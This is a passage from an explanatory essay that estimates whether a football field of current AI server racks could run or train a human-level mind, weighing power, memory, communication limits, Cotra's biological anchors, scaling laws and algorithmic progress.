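Each GB300 chip draws 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and supporting equipment, so the field's 144,000 chips would draw 305 megawatts. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, so 144,000 of those would draw 360 megawatts. The higher figure is 24 times the power of the machine in the Duke passage and enough for about 240,000 homes. All of that power would end up as heat, at about 67 kilowatts per square metre of the field, or nearly 70 times the strength of midday sunlight.

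Cooling and losses in the racks may leave only about 60 percent of the electricity from the grid for useful work, according to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*.

The racks and aisles already cover the field, so the cooling plant needs additional land. The research group Epoch AI measured three large AI sites from satellite images, and at one of them, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the server buildings cover only 10 percent of the land. At that ratio, one field of servers needs about nine more fields for everything else.

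| Site | Main buildings (football fields) | Whole site (football fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Tennessee | 13 | 73 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 67 | 650 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | not known | 2,060 |

Real data centres are much less crowded than the imaginary field, even inside the buildings. If Colossus has the 100,000 accelerators mentioned earlier, it has about 7,600 per football field of main building, a nineteenth of the 144,000 assumed here. But if all of Colossus can do 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a field-sized piece of it provides 7.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, thousands of times Carlsmith's figure.

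The crowded field would use about as much power as an entire AI campus. Microsoft's Fairwater design uses 450 megawatts to run hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026). Amazon's Rainier has nearly half a million of the company's own chips.

At the $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU that Goldman and Rapp report, the field's accelerators alone would cost between $3.6 billion and $5.8 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large buyer pays $2.31 an hour to own and run each GB300 chip, or $2.9 billion a year for the field. If every chip ran at full speed and a mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each mind would cost 92 cents an hour, less than the $3 at the bottom of Grace's range for 2015. But no real program comes close to full speed, and a mind would have other hardware requirements besides speed.

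### Memory runs out before speed

A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory attached to its GPUs and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. A football field of these racks would have up to 149 petabytes in total. Markram's 500 petabytes would require a little over three fields, so Lehrer's "several football fields" would be about right for memory today.

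Storing every synapse's strength would take 400 terabytes, which would fill the GPU memory of 20 racks, or about 1,400 chips, even though one chip is fast enough to run a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s mind. The field's GPUs would be fast enough for 580,000 such minds, but their memory could hold only about 100 brains at 400 terabytes each.

Language models need much less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of four Rubin chips.

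### Whether the racks add up to one mind

Multiplying the speed of one rack by 2,000 also assumes that the racks can work together. This assumption matters a great deal if a single mind needs all the racks, but hardly matters if they run thousands of separate minds, each on its own chips.

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors can't speed up the steps a program must do one after another, which limits how much they help. If a fraction *s* of the work is sequential and *N* processors share the rest, the program runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as on one processor. With 144,000 chips and 1 percent of the work sequential, the field is only about 100 times as fast as a single chip. It is about 990 times as fast if 0.1 percent of the work is sequential, and about 126,000 times as fast if one part in a million is.

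This should affect a brain-like program less than most, because neurons work in parallel. Byrnes points out that they are too slow for the brain to rely on calculations with more than a couple of sequential steps. A program can update all 86 billion neurons in parallel for one millisecond of simulated time, exchange the spikes, and then simulate the next millisecond.

The size of the field isn't a serious problem for such a program either. Light in optical fibre travels about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal takes 0.6 microseconds to cross the field from corner to corner. That is 1,200 cycles for a chip running at two billion cycles a second. But a millisecond is more than 1,600 times as long as the crossing, which leaves plenty of time even if the network's switches add several microseconds.

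Language models are more sequential, because each token depends on the one before it and each layer of the model depends on the previous layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers, its chips exchange results twice per layer, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges alone take a millisecond per token, so the model can't write more than 1,000 tokens a second, however many chips it has. The field can therefore run one such mind at most 100 times faster than the human-like pace of 10 tokens a second assumed earlier, not hundreds of thousands of times faster.

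Chips exchange data fastest within a rack. Nvidia describes the 72 GPUs of its GB200 rack, which preceded the GB300, as acting like "a single, massive GPU". In a Vera Rubin rack, each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others but only 0.45 terabytes a second with the rest of the data centre. A program spread over many racks therefore has to keep most of its data traffic within individual racks.

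Developers have had little reason to spread one running copy of a model across a whole field of servers. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025, and Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters, estimated from prices that one copy needed about 120 GPUs. Two racks now hold more than that. The model cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, and OpenAI shut it down that July.

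Memory bandwidth is another limit. A GB300 chip can read 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so it has to do about 300 operations with each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the arithmetic for one token would take 0.08 milliseconds, but reading the parameters would take 12.5 milliseconds at one byte each. A chip generating text for one user would therefore spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data.

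Data centres get round this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for, say, 150 conversations before reading the next. This makes it much cheaper to run 150 copies of a mind, but it doesn't make any of them faster.

In practice, leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their hardware's theoretical speed, and inference is often in single digits. These figures come from Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level GPU software, and are summarised in the company's *Research POV* (2025). At 5 percent, the GB300 field would still deliver 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 18,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

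### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Because moving data is often the bottleneck, AI Impacts also compared brains and computers by how much they communicate, in *Brain performance in TEPS*. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a supercomputer benchmark called Graph 500. In the benchmark, a computer searches an enormous network of randomly linked points, starting at one point and following the links outwards. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends mainly on how quickly the computer finds and moves data.

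In the brain, a synapse corresponds to a link, and each spike that reaches it counts as following the link once. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to get a range of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second. The Sequoia supercomputer in California had the best score in 2014, 2.3 × 10¹³, which is just above the bottom of that range. On a later Graph500 list, Japan's Fugaku scores 2 × 10¹⁴, about a third of the upper estimate. A cluster of 512 servers with Nvidia's H100 accelerators ranks second, so AI hardware can also do well at this kind of work.

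This method avoids guessing how many FLOP a spike is worth. Its range spans a factor of 36, compared with 10,000 for Carlsmith's. AI Impacts also estimates that the brain spends at least 10 percent of its energy on communication, which suggests that communication matters to it.

The method leaves out everything that happens inside a neuron, including whatever the dendrites compute, so AI Impacts treats the result as a minimum for simulating a brain's connections and firing. A point in the benchmark's network has 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand, but AI Impacts expects this to make little difference because search time depends mostly on the total number of links. The benchmark's random links should also be harder for a computer to handle than the brain's connections, if many of those are short.

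A rough calculation suggests that the field's network could carry the spikes. Suppose 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, and every arrival requires an eight-byte message from one rack to another, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes a second. By Nvidia's figures, the external links of 2,000 Vera Rubin racks can carry about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second in each direction, 40 times as much. Very short messages use a network inefficiently, so the real margin would be smaller. But a sensible program would reduce the traffic by sending each spike only once to each rack that contains its target synapses and distributing it from there.

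### Cannell's objection about sparse connections

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, objected to Byrnes's claim that a gaming PC would probably be enough. GPUs reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a small fraction of the cells around it, so a full grid of possible connections is mostly zeros. Cannell assumed a grid with ten times as many entries as the brain has synapses, updated 100 times a second. That takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times the 10¹⁴ that Byrnes considered a conservative upper limit.

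He added that a GPU running one brain can't reuse data the way it can when running a language model for many users, so it has to read a connection's strength from memory again for each use. If every operation needs one new byte, 10¹⁴ operations a second need 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of about 100 of the graphics cards Byrnes had in mind. A chip engineer in the discussion also found memory to be the problem. He estimated that 17 data-centre GPUs would in theory be fast enough for a brain, but that storing 68 terabytes of synapse strengths would take about 960.

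Supercomputer tests support Cannell's point about hardware. The HPCG benchmark has computers solve equations whose grids of coefficients are mostly zeros. LineShine leads TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) list with 22 petaflops, about 1 percent of its speed on dense arithmetic. El Capitan, which led TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) list, reached 17.4 petaflops, compared with 1,809 on dense arithmetic.

Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need one simulated synapse for every real one. The cortex contains closely connected groups of about 100 neurons, called minicolumns, and he suspects that a programmer who knew what a minicolumn does could write that function directly. A program could use a serial number where the brain represents something by a random set of active neurons.

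He also thinks the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated about 10 gigabytes, based on how small a language model could be and still hold as many facts as a person knows. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could read all of that 100 times a second. He later allowed for 100 gigabytes, which the card could read ten times a second. But most memories probably don't need checking at every moment, since people often fail to recall something until a friend reminds them.

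Cannell answered that a compact store of information isn't necessarily efficient to compute with. The brain might use many more synapses than it needs for storage because this saves operations. Byrnes tested this idea against GPT-3. He guessed that the language areas of the brain use 3 × 10¹² FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, while GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process something roughly comparable and learn from it. If the brain's extra synapses saved operations, the brain should have used fewer than GPT-3. However, the comparison depends on treating a pass through GPT-3 as a thought. Byrnes still lowered his odds for the gaming PC slightly after hearing Cannell's objections.

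Cannell's argument is stronger if the program has to copy the brain's circuits, while Byrnes's relies on better algorithms that nobody has written yet. The difference could determine whether a gaming PC is enough, but it matters much less for a football field of servers. A single GB300 rack can do more than Cannell's 10¹⁷ operations a second. Five Vera Rubin racks have enough GPU memory for 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, and 70 times the bandwidth his estimate requires. Even if they had to fetch 64 bytes for every byte the program needed, they would have just enough bandwidth.

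### Whether hardware can keep improving

Dettmers, who estimated in 2015 that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, made a broader argument about the limits of hardware in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate anything. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, because the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. A large memory on a chip is therefore slower than a small one made with the same technology. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip with 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use that speed.

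According to Dettmers, GPU performance relative to cost peaked around 2018, and the gains since then have come from features that designers can add only once. These include circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements to whole server racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI's data on chip prices contradict part of this. The performance that buyers got per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't count as progress. By this measure, a GB300 offers 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, which came out two years after Dettmers's supposed peak.

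The trend has been uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI also bases its figures on theoretical peak speeds, and Dettmers mainly argues that memory can't keep up with those speeds.

According to SemiAnalysis, the newer Vera Rubin chips are about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200's at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. They have no more memory than the GB300's. This fits Dettmers's view that designers are relying on lower precision. But memory bandwidth is about 2.8 times as high, a large improvement in the area he sees as the main limit. Dettmers expected faster memory, but he didn't think it would improve GPUs in any meaningful way.

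Fu replied to the idea of a hardware wall by arguing that software could make much better use of existing chips. If a training run uses 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, better software could in principle make it up to five times faster without new hardware. Fu also pointed out that the AI models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they didn't yet show what the newest chips could do.

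Even without further hardware improvements, a football field of today's racks would have the speed that Dettmers's own 2015 estimate of the brain requires. Vera Rubin racks doing 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would fill less than half the field. At 20 percent utilisation, matching the estimate would take about two fields.

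## Estimating the computing needed to train the system

A field of GB300 racks could be fast enough to run a human-level system but far too slow to train one. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, so it needs 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to generate 10 tokens a second. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters. That comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a machine just fast enough to generate those 10 tokens a second would have needed about 2,900 years to train GPT-3.

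At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, the field would deliver 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to train GPT-3 in about 36 minutes or to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the utilisation Fu reported for leading training runs, but Nvidia has managed it on a smaller scale. The Russian news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) describes a training system that got 1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from each of 12,288 GB300 chips, or 42 percent of their peak if Nvidia used 16-bit numbers. The field has nearly 12 times as many chips, and they would have to work together equally well.

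### Cotra's reference points

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a human-level system, so forecasters have looked for clues in biology. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Epoch AI describes as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from human-level AI, but Cotra thought a single model with such an effect would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. All her figures assume the training methods of 2020.

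Cotra's lowest reference point is a human lifetime. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP by then. The field of servers would do that much in about two hours. Using this figure directly assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a child, which Cotra doubted. Models were already using much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and babies may be born with some understanding of faces, objects and language. Manufactured things also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000.

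She then gave less weight to amounts of computing that companies could already afford, reasoning that one of them would have built such a system if it were that cheap. This raised her median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The highest reference point is evolution. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra guessed that 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at a typical moment, and that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm whose computing she estimated at 10,000 FLOP/s. That gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. The football field of servers would take about 2 × 10¹³ years to match that, about 1,600 times the age of the universe.

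Training probably doesn't need as much computing as evolution used. Animal populations were far larger than a search for intelligence required, and luck often decided which animals reproduced. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP, which is less than one second of evolution by Cotra's count. She gave 90 percent odds that evolution's total or less would be enough. However, the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate covers only the animals' nervous systems, and re-running evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

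### Training a brain-sized network

Cotra put most weight on a third approach, which treats the system as an ordinary neural network about as large as a brain. She assumed that it would run on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses. The computing needed to train it is then:

FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

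The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This may be about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but it could be years for one learning to run a business. The number of examples grows with the size of the model, and Cotra estimated it as 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸, where *P* is the number of parameters.

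Cotra tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The model has 3 billion parameters and needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ training examples. If each example is an hour of play at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2020, Cotra estimated that this would cost $200 million, which might explain why nobody had done it. The football field of servers could do it in under two days.

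For the brain-sized network, the number of examples rises to 6.5 × 10¹⁴. If each example lasts a year, the total is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 10³⁸ for long horizons. If each lasts 32 seconds, the total is 2 × 10³², which is 20 times her median for short horizons. The difference is presumably because she combined ranges of values instead of multiplying single central ones.

Cotra's remaining reference point is the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. If developers could describe a brain-like system with that many parameters, it would need far fewer training examples, and the median would fall to 3 × 10³³ FLOP even with horizons of years. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about the same size. By this reasoning, the game-learning model should have cost only a few million dollars to train, and researchers would probably have built it already.

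The table shows Cotra's median estimates, how long the field of servers would take to reach each, and how likely she thinks each is to be the best guide to the minimum computing required.

| Reference point | FLOP | Time on the field | Cotra's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | 2 hours | – |
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10²⁸ | 2.2 years | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2,200 years | 20% |
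| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 660,000 years | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 6.6 million years | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, about a year | 10³⁸ | 22 billion years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 22 trillion years | 10% |

The last 10 percent is for the possibility that training takes even more than evolution did.

Performing 10³¹ FLOP in 100 days would take about 8,000 fields of servers. At the GPU prices Goldman and Rapp reported, the accelerators alone would cost at least $29 trillion, and they would use roughly two-thirds of the world's electricity. But if a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, just one of those chips would be fast enough to run the trained system.

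### What developers actually use

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the football field of servers 40 days. This FLOP estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For some other models, developers publish so little that Epoch AI estimates the computing used from benchmark scores.

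Newer models have probably used more computing. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would take the football field of servers about a year.

Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computing as Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. That amount was clearly not enough for human-level AI with the methods developers had, or they would have reached it years earlier. But her median for a brain-sized network with a short horizon is 20,000 times what Grok 4's training used.

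These totals cover only the final training run. Developers first run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research computing budgets went to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, their estimate was 9.6 percent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, it was 22.6 percent (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai).

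At those ratios, a developer needs four to ten times the cost of the final run, so a 40-day run on the field becomes a project of six to fourteen months. The multiple may be smaller in FLOP than in dollars because chips sit idle more often during experiments, as Denain and Wu point out. A competitor who already knows which ideas work can also skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher percentage fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

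Leading developers already have more computing power than one football field of servers would provide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so OpenAI had nearly five fields' worth of computing power. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. At 40 percent utilisation, half of its year-end capacity could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, which is Cotra's adjusted figure for a lifetime.

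### Scaling laws

Developers kept making their training runs larger because the results were predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a language model's size and amount of training data to its prediction error. To measure the error, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have an error of zero.

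Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known scaling law in 2022, using more than 400 models. With the constants that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024, it is:

error = 1.82 + 482/*N*⁰·³⁴⁸ + 2,085/*D*⁰·³⁶⁶

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. No amount of computing can bring the error below 1.82, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For a given amount of computing, the error is close to its lowest when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

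| Computing | Parameters | Tokens | Error above 1.82 | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | 0.142 | 14.1% |
| One field for 100 days | 3 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.040 | 15.6% |
| Ten fields | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.026 | 15.8% |
| A hundred fields | 3 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.018 | 15.9% |
| No limit | – | – | 0 | 16.2% |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a third of the remaining error above 1.82, so the gain gets smaller each time. Going from one field of servers to ten raises the typical probability by 0.2 percentage points, and going from ten to a hundred raises it by about 0.1. The exact values are uncertain because the formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and the row for one field extrapolates to 200 times that size.

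Data could run short before computing does. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, including images, audio and video. The hundred-field run would need about 640 trillion tokens, more than the low end of that range. Adding machines also stops making a run faster at some point, because each round of adjustments to the model must finish before the next starts, and each round takes a minimum time.

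The formula gives a rough check on Cotra's work. A network with her 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about 10³¹ FLOP. This agrees with her median for short horizons, although she made her estimate two years before Hoffmann and colleagues published theirs.

### Prediction error and ability

A small fall in prediction error can accompany a large gain in ability, because the error is an average over every token, and most tokens don't require much thought. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult calculation. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10 percent to 90 percent, it goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable at calculation. Its average error falls by only 0.002, much less than the 0.013 reduction that nine extra fields would bring.

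The reverse can happen too. OpenAI used an enormous training run to make GPT-4.5, a very large model that it soon shut down. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

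Scores on practical tests have risen steadily while computing has multiplied. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, while training computing grew fivefold annually. Better training methods also contributed to these gains, so the comparison doesn't show how many points a larger server farm would add. The index also has no score that marks human-level ability.

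The length of the tasks that models can finish is more relevant to Cotra's horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her report, notes that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. It concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short for human-level AI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from, not the length of the jobs it can do afterwards. If models trained largely on predicting the next token can work for hours, skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones. Cotra had listed this as a reason her larger figures might be too high. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 60 million times smaller than her median for a nine-hour horizon. Better methods since 2020 explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it.

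### Why people learn from less data

Cotra calculated that a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players usually train for a few years. The field's 100-day run in the table above would use text that would take a person nearly 700,000 years to read. If a machine could learn from as little data as a person does, most of that computing would be unnecessary.

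At Bettencourt's figure of a trillion pixels a day, a sighted 32-year-old has seen about 10¹⁶ pixels, far more than the number of tokens in any model's training data. But people blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't explain much of the difference.

Cotra suspected that models learn less efficiently than people partly because of the standard training method, which makes the same kind of small correction after every example, whereas a person can reason about what an example implies. She thought evolution had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. Researchers were unlikely to design anything as efficient by hand, she thought, and would more likely have to train a model to learn well. Since it can take months to see which of two learners is better, this training would require long horizons and something like 10³⁸ FLOP.

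Byrnes made the opposite case in 2021 in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He assumed, without fully endorsing the idea, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand but haven't yet discovered. If so, a machine using the algorithm should need about as much data as a person, and scaling laws measured on other kinds of networks wouldn't apply to it. Cotra's argument about companies would also fail, because no company could have bought an algorithm that nobody had found.

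Byrnes also rejected most of Cotra's thousandfold adjustment. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer needs to match the brain, so raising it because human designs are worse than nature's counts the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes used energy as an example. By his rough figures, a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. That figure already includes the computer's inefficiency, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by another 1,000 because machines are generally less efficient than living things.

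Byrnes expected the true figure to be well below 10²⁴, because simpler code could replace some neural circuits. For example, a programmer could replace a simple circuit of rhythm-producing neurons with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. He thought it plausible (a probability above 25 percent) that training a human-level system from scratch would cost less than $10 million. At the SemiAnalysis price of $2.31 per chip-hour, running the field of servers for two hours would cost about $640,000.

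Byrnes's objection to double counting is convincing, but it answers only part of Cotra's case. The adjustment also covered the extra data that models need and whatever babies inherit, and Byrnes avoids the data problem only by assuming that someone finds the algorithm. The size of the genome gives him some support. It holds 750 million bytes, about half a million times too few to record the strength of every synapse, so people can't inherit much detailed knowledge, and most of what they inherit must be rules for growing a brain and learning. But evolution may have needed an enormous search to find those rules. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to find equally good ones quickly, because the standard training method had been used for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient with data.

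The evidence so far supports Cotra on this point. Astral Codex Ten observes that no fundamentally new approach had replaced the existing one by 2026, and that AI had improved mainly through more computing and steady refinements. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who allowed that AI might succeed by another route first.

Even with the right algorithm, two hours is probably too short. Language models train quickly because they can learn from many texts at once, but a child's later lessons depend on earlier ones. If a brain-like system has to learn from its experience in order, its speed depends on how quickly the servers can simulate each moment. Suppose simulating a millisecond of brain activity takes ten microseconds, mostly to exchange signals between chips. The system would then learn at 100 times human speed, and 32 years of experience would take nearly four months, however many racks the field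 has. Copies that learned different things in parallel and then combined their knowledge could shorten this. Byrnes also thought that 30 years was more than necessary, since the brightest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. Fifteen years of experience at that speed would take about eight weeks.

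## Adjusting the estimate for the algorithm

On Byrnes's assumptions, the football field of servers might train a human-level system in about eight weeks, but it would need 22 billion years to train one of Cotra's brain-sized networks. Most of that gap comes from the different learning algorithms they assume. The hardware needed to run the finished system also depends on the algorithm.

Write H(T, A) for the computing power that an algorithm A needs to do a task T at a given speed on ordinary chips. The least hardware that could possibly do the task is then:

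H_min(T) = the lowest value of H(T, A) among all algorithms A that can do T

The brain runs one such algorithm, B, on cells. An estimate like Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a guess at H(T, B), the computing power needed to run B on chips. If the guess is right, H_min is at most 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and may be much lower. But developers can only use algorithms they know, and nobody knows B. The task may take far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with known algorithms, and if none of them can do it, no number of servers will be enough.

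The computing power needed to imitate an old games console can depend heavily on the method. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 million cycles a second. In a 2025 update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes a programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly and struggled to reach full speed on a PC running at 3 billion cycles a second. In the 1990s, rougher imitations had played the same games on PCs running at 25 million cycles a second, usually with patches for particular games. Another program simulated every transistor of very old machines, and in 2011 it couldn't run Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available.

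Byrnes thinks that someone who understood how the brain learns could avoid a similar kind of waste by writing the learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He thinks this would reduce the computation needed by perhaps a factor of 100, but admits he has no calculation behind that figure. Some of the brain's machinery may also exist only because of what the brain is made of. He suspects that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, and that a chip wouldn't need it.

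### Chess and image recognition

Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to beat Kasparov in 1997, and today a program on a phone can beat any grandmaster. Phones are much faster than the home computers of 1997, so this comparison reflects both better chips and better programs.

The size of a chess program's neural network is a more direct clue to how hard the task is. In 2018 Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". In a rough check, Byrnes guessed that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The parameter count slightly understates the program's computation, because the network applies the same parameters all over the board and examines many positions before each move. Even so, Moravec's guess that Kasparov played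 chess with one-thirtieth of his brain's efficiency now looks far too high.

Christiano pointed out that people used to think chess drew on all of a player's intelligence. He thinks that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

For image recognition there is a proper measurement. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown counted the operations that later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). That is a halving about every 15 months. Because the target stayed at AlexNet's accuracy, we can't tell from this figure how much computing the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the best networks of 2019, or whether they could have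 matched them at all.

### Language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) similarly collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that also allowed for improving methods. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000-fold. Growth in computing contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

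Anson Ho, who led that work, has since criticized it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he explains that his formula assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Estimates from 2025 still disagree. Ho lists several whose central values run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges from about 2-fold to 200-fold or more. A common approach is to measure how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls, but few models have both a known amount of training computing and comparable scores. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computing. Taken literally,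 that one-month gain compounds to a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning before it answers. He is uneasy about the estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, is about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

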